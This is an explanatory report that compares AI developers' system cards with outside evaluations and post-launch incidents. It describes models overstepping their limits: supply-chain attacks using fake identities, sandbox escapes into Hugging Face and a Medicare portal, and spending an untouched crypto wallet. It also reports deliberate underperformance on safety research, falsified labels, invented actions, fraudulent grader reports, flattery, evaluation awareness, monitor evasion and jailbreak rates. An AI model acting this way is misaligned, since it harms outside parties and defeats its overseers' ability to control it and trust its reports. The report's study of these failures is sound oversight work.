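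In some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in a component that other programs rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which Astra picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and created fake identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs it argued against security reviews that had spotted the problem.

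OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in scope, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 12% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure what OpenAI missed. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target was a service planted next to the assigned one, while in AISI's, the model had access to what looked like the whole internet. AISI's test also gave ambiguous permission. Astra often asked the user before acting (81%, by AISI's count), but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. In 27% of cases it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the reply.

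Evaluation awareness could also push the two results in opposite directions. If Astra recognized the honeypot, OpenAI's rate would be too low. But if it decided that AISI's open-source projects were imaginary, it may have attacked them more readily because no one would be harmed, making AISI's rate too high. Astra frequently considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. AISI didn't know how much this affected the attacks. Believing the environment was simulated wouldn't fully excuse them, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models acted out of bounds after wrongly deciding that part of their environment was simulated.

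The disagreement about whether Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to explain. Astra did better than Sol in every one of OpenAI's tests of restrictions, but AISI found the reverse. In the longer report AISI published on September 28, Astra completed a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of tests. Some of the gap may come from skill, because a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. But both companies' customers and AISI presumably care most about finished attacks.

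OpenAI's summary of AISI's work has no comparison with Sol, so readers of the card would learn about the failure but not that AISI had found a regression. AISI may not have had the comparison ready by launch day, since the card mentions follow-up experiments. But the card's change log, which runs to September 29, records no update to AISI's results. AISI's later figure is also more than twice the 12% in the card. The two figures probably cover different scenarios or count different actions, and neither is a good estimate of how Astra behaves in ordinary work.

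Clearer instructions helped a lot in both sets of results. Constantin reports that on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 once AISI told the model more plainly that anything unlisted was out of bounds. This is useful to a company deploying Astra, and suggests that the model's main problem is assuming it has permission, not defying orders. Four full attacks in 49 runs is still too many for a company to rely on instructions alone.

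### False labels and a warning about low rates

Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. In one, which simulated research into the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs.

Chance can't explain a difference of about 200-fold. Even with only 100 runs, Sol's true rate in this task was very likely above 25%, and Astra's was very likely below 0.3%. Apollo and OpenAI therefore agree that Astra deceives less than Sol, at least during testing.

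Apollo also ran 20,000 versions in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. A rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34 false labels. So the explanation made a difference, perhaps because Astra responded to the harm or because the explanation made the test's purpose more obvious. When Astra did falsify labels, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a human who asked about it, or withheld a correction.

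Despite the large improvement, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. At the second-highest level of reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo couldn't make the more useful comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. It also had only three days for its tests.

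A tester with more to gain from a dramatic result could have led with the 200-fold improvement or the model that lies to its supervisors. Apollo's caution makes it more credible but leaves readers with little to conclude. If a low rate is weak evidence when the model suspects a test, then many of the low rates that developers report are weak evidence too.

### Where the outside tests agreed with OpenAI

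OpenAI and an outside tester both found Astra more resistant than Sol to attacks hidden in web pages and documents. OpenAI reports that in its own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks and Sol 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems, used 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

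These numbers look far apart, but OpenAI's are for one attack and Gray Swan's are for 15. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working on Astra, at least one of 15 would work with probability

1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%.

The same calculation for Sol gives about 44%. This conversion is only rough, because real attempts aren't independent and the two sets of attacks were different. But it does show that success rates of 0.21% and 8.5% are much closer than they seem. Gray Swan found Astra a bit weaker than OpenAI's figure implies, and Sol a bit stronger.

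AISI also supported OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch much if the model doesn't need to write any. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task Astra could do without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. AISI and OpenAI measured different things, so the rates aren't comparable, but both results point in the same direction.

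Outside testers can also miss failures that the developer later finds. AISI's tests included simulations in which Astra helped with safety research at an imaginary AI company, and AISI found no case of the model sabotaging the work. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, two months later, OpenAI found that Astra had been underperforming on real safety research tasks and that the company's own monitors had mostly missed it.

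AISI might have missed this because the behavior didn't occur in its simulations, or because a model that deliberately underperforms looks much like one that finds the task hard. OpenAI had warned in the card that deliberate underperformance is hard to identify from a model's actions alone. AISI accurately reported that it found no sabotage in its tests, but readers who took this as a finding about Astra's behavior in general were wrong.

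### Two early examples

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 on the day the model came out. People and AI agents held more than a thousand conversations with o3, which had no tools for running code in these tests. Transluce found that o3 frequently claimed to have run code anyway. When asked for a large prime number, it described generating and checking one, but the number it gave was divisible by 3. When the user pointed out the error, o3 replied that it had made a copying mistake and that the correct number was lost. In other conversations, it claimed to have used its own laptop.

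OpenAI's card for o3 covered related problems. OpenAI reported the rise in made-up facts about people and Apollo's finding that o3 had promised not to use a tool and then used it. It also advised users to watch for differences between what the model said and what it did. But someone reading the card would not have expected o3 to invent a laptop. OpenAI and Transluce agreed on the failure in general terms, but only Transluce described how it would appear to users.

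Transluce's findings can't be compared with OpenAI's on rate, because Transluce was looking for strange behavior rather than sampling normal use. "Frequently" therefore describes how often the behavior appeared when people pushed the model. Transluce also found that o1 and o3-mini claimed actions they hadn't taken, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did so more than its ordinary chat models. That suggests the cause is how OpenAI trained its reasoning models rather than a fault particular to o3. When OpenAI released GPT-5 four months later, it reported a rate for this kind of deception, with o3 as the baseline. Transluce's work may have influenced that, though OpenAI was already studying the problem.

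That August, OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously published tests of each other's models. In June and July, each had run its own alignment tests on models the other already sold, with some of the usual filters relaxed. Although competitors have reason to look for failures in each other's models, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models overall, or better.

Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In simulated conversations, both gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, with little resistance. OpenAI had reported in an earlier card that GPT-4o responded safely to about 99% of standard harmful requests but only about 71% of a harder set. The lower figure made Anthropic's results fairly predictable, though they would have shocked someone who had read only the higher one. OpenAI had published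 no card for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of the questions but also made far more errors. Anthropic had said little about this trade-off in the Opus 4 card. OpenAI also found the Claude models easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic couldn't have reported this comparison in its card because it had tested only Claude models.

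Both companies cautioned against treating the results as an exact ranking. Each had developed its tests while working on its own models, so it had less experience getting sensible behavior out of its competitor's. The exercise was more useful for finding what a developer hadn't thought to test than for determining whose model was safer.

### Reading the card instead of testing the model

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers didn't test any models.

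Simula's strongest criticism is that Anthropic led with a reassuring headline and reported regressions less prominently below it. AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, a regression Anthropic included in the card. Simula also lists the regressions on hidden instructions and self-harm.

AISI measured one kind of misaligned behavior, while Anthropic's launch post used an overall score to call the model's misaligned behavior similar to that of Opus 4.8, so the two findings may not conflict. A ratio can also mislead, because seven times a very low rate is still low, and Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates. The article describes the finding as the model working against tests of its own behavior, which is more specific than AISI's usual test, in which a model assists with safety research at a simulated company.

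The criticism applies more to the launch post than to the card, because the card's summary mentions some of the regressions. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the pattern was common across the industry.

According to Simula, outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best capability scores because the scores depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula also thought Anthropic had become less open about test questions leaking into its training data, but still rated it above OpenAI and Google on that subject.

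The outside test and the developer's card agreed more closely for an earlier Claude model. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run small businesses, put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model agreed on prices with its competitors, lied to suppliers, and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had decided not to pay. In its card, published the same day, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a single narrow goal. That description is accurate, but a shopkeeper would understand the problem much better from the example of the unpaid refund.

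### Testing Chinese models without asking

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders can test them without the company's permission, and the company can't limit testing time or review the results. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models alongside American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with.

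Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published its own rating of R1 as moderately safe, which sounds much better than 94% because it covered the model's answers to harmful requests in general. DeepSeek also reported that jailbreaks made R1 much less safe, and that downloadable models were more exposed because they lack the filters a company runs on its own service. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore identified the same weakness and differed mainly in which result they emphasized.

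CAISI was independent of DeepSeek but not of the American government, which wanted the world to use American AI. For example, it chose to test whether DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives but did not run an equivalent test for American government narratives. This doesn't make the jailbreak figure wrong, but an evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have other interests.

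The US and UK bodies have since worked together on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber skills, according to a July 2026 entry on AISI's site. AISI separately estimated that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind the closed models at the frontier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Because these tests measure a dangerous capability, readers may see a lower score as either good or bad news.

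The same site reports that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, a result that applies to every country's models. This is not a surprise, because developers list reward hacking in their own cards. But cheating makes the scores on such tests less reliable, including the scores that developers and governments use to decide how dangerous a model is.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

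METR's work at Anthropic is the deepest outside check so far on any developer's published claims. It concerned the risk that AI could greatly speed up AI research, bringing dangerous capabilities before a company has prepared for them. It did not concern a failure of one model.

Months earlier, in its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR had objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. It was also skeptical of a survey Anthropic had used, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up directly.

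The public report estimated that AI had not yet doubled the pace. METR thought this understated the acceleration. In its own assessment, published on November 5, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that it covered only well-specified tasks.

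METR and Anthropic hardly disagreed on the numbers. Anthropic's private estimate was just under 2 and METR's was about 2, both well within a range of 1.3 to 3. They also agreed that the pace was rising. In the three senses set out above, this is one of the closest agreements between a developer and an outside reviewer.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 are practically the same measurement but have different consequences. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public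 version.

Anthropic's securities filing for investors differed in wording from the public report, and the company changed the filing within days. Cotra, writing in early November, quotes it as saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.2. The next day it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not observations of current ones.

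The policy gives an expectation the same weight as an observation, so Anthropic fully conceded the point about the threshold. Within a week, it had accepted METR's conclusion without conceding METR's evidence, and it still disputed, or at least had not confirmed, that its current models had already doubled the pace.

System cards are a poor place to look for this kind of information. A card describes one model, and Anthropic's September card addressed the question partly by listing ways in which Fable 5.1 fell short of human researchers. Such a list can be accurate even if the company as a whole is moving twice as fast, because a model can save a researcher half a day without replacing them. Prospective investors were therefore the readers most likely to learn of the threshold that week. Companies face penalties under securities law if they leave a material risk out of a filing, but customers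 reading a system card have no comparable protection.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, after seeing an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The November criticism is more credible because METR doesn't object to everything it reviews.

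### Why commissioned tests are only partly independent

OpenAI commissioned most of the tests of Astra described here, meaning that it gave the testers early access and put their results in its card. Commissioned testers can do things that outsiders can't, such as examine a model before its release, read its full reasoning, or switch off its filters. In return, the developer gets some control over the result, even if it never asks for changes.

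AISI designed its own supply-chain test, and Apollo used its own environments, but the developer still decides whom to invite. If a company invites groups that specialize in sabotage and none that specialize in medical advice, the outside assessments it publishes will cover sabotage and not medical advice. None of the outside tests of Astra covered above dealt with ordinary factual errors. The developer also decides which version of the model to provide. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative" version and has to rely on OpenAI's statement that it was representative.

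A short deadline favors tests that a group has already built, and those are the tests a developer is most likely to know about. Apollo had three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. It ran one scenario 30,000 times in that period because a computer does the work, but three days is too short to read many of the transcripts, notice something odd, and build and run a new scenario around it. Transluce's finding about o3 came from that slower kind of work.

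OpenAI summarized AISI's results in a few paragraphs and included the parts that looked bad for Astra. In the original PDF, the outside alignment tests start on page 41, about 20 pages after OpenAI's own, and AISI's work on monitoring starts on page 70. AISI then published a 32-page report that included the unfavorable comparison with Sol. Readers got both accounts because AISI is a government body that can publish separately. A small company that depends on developers for future access might hesitate to do the same, although there is no evidence that any of these testers did.

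METR's agreement with Anthropic shows how a tester can protect itself. Although Anthropic redacted heavily, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, but they can't currently see it.

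Fully independent testers avoid these problems, but they usually start after launch, with the filters on and the model's reasoning hidden, and they often can't afford thousands of long runs. AISI has shown that raising the amount of computing power a model may use changes how capable it appears, so an independent test can understate what the model is able to do. Developers' own tests may instead understate what it is inclined to do.

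For each case, the table shows whether the two sides agree in each of the three senses. "Not comparable" means the two sides measured different things, as they usually do for rates.

| Case and outside tester | Same failure named? | Same direction? | Similar rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra going out of scope (AISI) | Yes, in the card | No. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol, AISI found it worse | No, 0% against 12% and 29.2%, in very different tests |
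| Astra deceiving people (Apollo) | Yes | Yes, better than Sol | Not comparable |
| Astra following hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | Yes | Yes, better than Sol | Roughly, after allowing for 15 attempts |
| Astra being harder to monitor (AISI) | Yes | Yes, worse than earlier models | Not comparable |
| Astra holding back on safety research (AISI) | No. AISI found no sabotage, OpenAI later found underperformance | Unknown | Unknown |
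| o3 inventing actions (Transluce) | Partly | Unclear | Not comparable |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helping with misuse (Anthropic) | Yes for GPT-4o; no card for GPT-4.1 | Not tested | Not comparable |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declining factual questions (OpenAI) | Barely | Not tested | No rate in the card |
| Mythos 5 compromising safety research (AISI, cited by Simula) | Yes, in the card | No. Worse, against "similar" overall in the launch post | Not comparable |
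| Opus 4.6 deceiving others for profit (Andon Labs) | Yes | Yes, worse than earlier models | Not comparable |
| DeepSeek R1 giving in to jailbreaks (CAISI) | Yes | Not tested | Not comparable |
| AI speeding up Anthropic's research (METR) | Yes | Yes, faster | Yes, just under 2 against about 2, on either side of a threshold |

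## What did incidents after launch reveal?

An incident can expose a failure that nobody thought to test for. Some recent incidents can be compared with the system card of the model that caused them, but many involved models that the developer never released and so never wrote a card for. Other incidents became public after a launch but had happened earlier, during the developer's own testing.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

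On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It published the longer account on May 2, about a week after the rollout. Users could already see the flattery, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet.

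OpenAI wrote no system card for the update because it wrote cards only for big launches and considered this a fairly subtle change. It later admitted that it had said too little in the release notes. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have disclosed the sycophancy in a card either, because it had no pre-launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

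OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, since people often like flattery. That preference may also have helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurements looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to list known limitations even for small updates. Its GPT-5 card, published that August, covered sycophancy near the beginning.

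### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

OpenAI gave customers a better warning in its card for GPT-5.6, published on July 9, 2026. It listed the six most important things to know at the front, starting with the finding that in coding tests the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low".

Within about a week of launch, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the model cleared a database by running destructive tests. In another, the investor Matt Shumer, who had given the model full access to his Mac, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on it.

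In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on July 16, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions mostly happened when users had given the model full access without the usual protections. The model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one.

This explanation only partly matches the card's warning. Running destructive tests that nobody asked for clearly goes beyond the user's intent, but deleting the wrong folder may just be carelessness. Still, a customer who had read the card's first page would have had good reason to limit the model's access. The card's reassurance about low rates was less useful, because a user can lose everything in a single deletion.

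### The Hugging Face intrusion

Also in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on the ExploitGym hacking exercises. They escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated from the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the exercises. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

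An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part, which included reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, its staff had seen several signs of trouble before the intrusion:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
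- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. They decided that the run didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7.

Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, after another internal alert, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21.

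OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed or misjudged the signs for almost two months. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, but the same post acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days earlier.

The post also described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later the company clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, so no launch document would have covered it.

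GPT-5.6 Sol did have a card, published two days before agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems. In it, OpenAI said the model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The intrusion doesn't clearly contradict this, because the research model had found the main way in and Sol's agents could use passwords and methods that other agents had posted on the message board. But a test of one model working alone can't show what it will do with another model's discoveries.

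OpenAI's summary of the investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, lists causes that would also be hard to spot in an ordinary test score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept looking for ways to finish tasks that may have been impossible. Most of the agents already had the answer but wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

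### OpenAI's 19 cases

Another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on September 7 that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks.

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the wiki incident. Under the European code, a company must tell regulators about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and about serious harm within fifteen. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit either category well.

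OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on September 16. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that all six cases came from unreleased models.

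A month later, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The grading model marked some of the resulting answers correct, so the test may have rewarded behavior it should have detected.

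One of the 19 can be compared with a card. On June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to finish a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The GPT-5.6 card, published thirteen days later, included a general warning about this kind of failure. OpenAI couldn't have included the wallet case because it didn't discover it until September.

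#### The Australian Medicare portal

While researching public healthcare costs on June 18, an OpenAI research model got into restricted parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI hasn't named the model, so the incident can't be compared with a model card. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI did not confirm this in its published account.

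Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline of the breach from press reports and OpenAI's statement. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while checking old records after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. On September 24, Prime Minister Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

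OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about eight of those twelve weeks. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but a disclosure rule couldn't have. For the other four weeks, OpenAI knew and didn't tell the government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during those four weeks, though no public evidence suggests that the launch affected the timing.

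### Claude's attacks on real systems

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, it found a fourth that the first search had missed. Anthropic described all four in a September report.

In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access and was attacking an imaginary target. The outside company that built the tests had left the real internet connected by mistake. The four incidents were these:

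- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library used by Python programmers. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its imaginary target, and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' systems but stopped when it realized that they were real.
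- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026.

Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

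Anthropic published early to tell people quickly, but its first account was too favorable to the model. It later wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what the model had said. OpenAI waited for a fuller investigation of the Medicare breach and left the government uninformed. A developer could reduce both problems by reporting the facts at once and explaining them later.

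Anthropic's cards had described milder versions of both behaviors. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords. The June card for Mythos 5 had also reported an increase in reckless actions. But Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no sign of misbehavior this severe.

In October, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall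 impact minimal, but removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

### Why the launch documents missed these incidents

A failure not predicted in a launch document has three obvious explanations. The developer's tests may have been unable to find it. The tests may have found it, and the developer played it down in the document. Or it may have happened in internal work that launch documents don't cover.

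**The tests couldn't find the failure.** OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which explains most of the GPT-4o case. The testers' doubts complicate this explanation, because they gave OpenAI a warning, though not a measurement. Anthropic likewise had never run a cybersecurity test that both mixed signs of a real and a simulated internet and had no solution within the permitted limits.

Anthropic's June launch post is the best candidate for a document that played down a failure, because it left out the increase in reckless actions that the Mythos 5 card reported. But Anthropic didn't know about the attacks on real systems when it wrote the post. OpenAI put its warning about GPT-5.6 at the front of the card, so a customer could fairly complain only that it said too little about how much damage the model could do.

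**The incident happened in internal work.** This reason accounts for the most incidents, including most of the Hugging Face intrusion, the Medicare breach and the first six cases in OpenAI's framework. Developers test and use many models that the public has never heard of. By May 2026, METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepped their instructions, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In one, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR's systems.

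None of these explanations fully accounts for Anthropic's incidents, which happened in tests that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. When Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card in February, it already had a record of a real attack during a test in January, but nobody had noticed the attack, and the company didn't find the record until August.

The public evidence leaves some cases unresolved. OpenAI hasn't shown whether a better test would have caught GPT-5.6 deleting home folders, and calling this an honest mistake doesn't rule out recklessness. The employees who knew about the German wiki may not have told their managers, or the managers may have decided not to publish.

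| Incident and model | Date | Did the card name this kind of failure? | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, GPT-4o update | April 2025 | No card for the update | By April 27 | Within days; full account May 2 | No test, and testers' doubts overruled |
| Deleted files, GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Partly, at the front of the card | By July 16 | July 16 | Not a clear miss |
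| Hugging Face, mainly an unreleased OpenAI model | July 2026 | No card for the main model; overreach named for GPT-5.6 Sol | July 20, after signs from late May | July 20 to Hugging Face, July 21 to the public | Internal work |
| German wiki, unnamed OpenAI model | Earlier in 2026 | No comparison possible | Weeks before the press, by employees' account | After Reuters reported it | Internal work; reason for silence unclear |
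| Medicare portal, unnamed OpenAI model | June 18, 2026 | No comparison possible | Mid-August | September 10 to the government | Internal work |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, GPT-5.6 Sol family | June 26, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | September | October | Internal testing, found after the card |
| Malicious code, Claude Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | Yes, but milder | By July 30 | July 30 | Tests didn't warn of this severity |
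| Attack on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 | By July 2026 | Unclear | By July 30 | July 30 | Attack in a test went unnoticed |
| Break-ins, unreleased Claude model | By July 2026 | No comparison possible | By July 30 | July 30 | Internal work |
| Break-ins, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Unclear | August | September | Attack in a test went unnoticed |
| False police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | After about two months; public report in October | Unclear |

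### What the developers changed

The incidents led both companies to change their tests. OpenAI built its honeypot test for Astra after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic now tests its models on a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. OpenAI also paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its security.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", first in its August risk report and then in the Fable 5.1 card. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its newest model, Mythos 5.1, about 30%, so worse behavior in that scenario was not the reason for the higher estimate. Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action only after saying that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently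 on the real internet.

The higher rating mostly reflects less confidence in the evidence. Anthropic had overlooked serious misbehavior in its own tests, so good results on those tests were less reassuring. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated.

Both companies now publish some failures without waiting for a launch. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models beyond the system cards, with clear criteria for what to report and when. OpenAI's disclosure page can include unreleased models. In a case from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. OpenAI had published that case by October 16, while Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach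 for 84 days.
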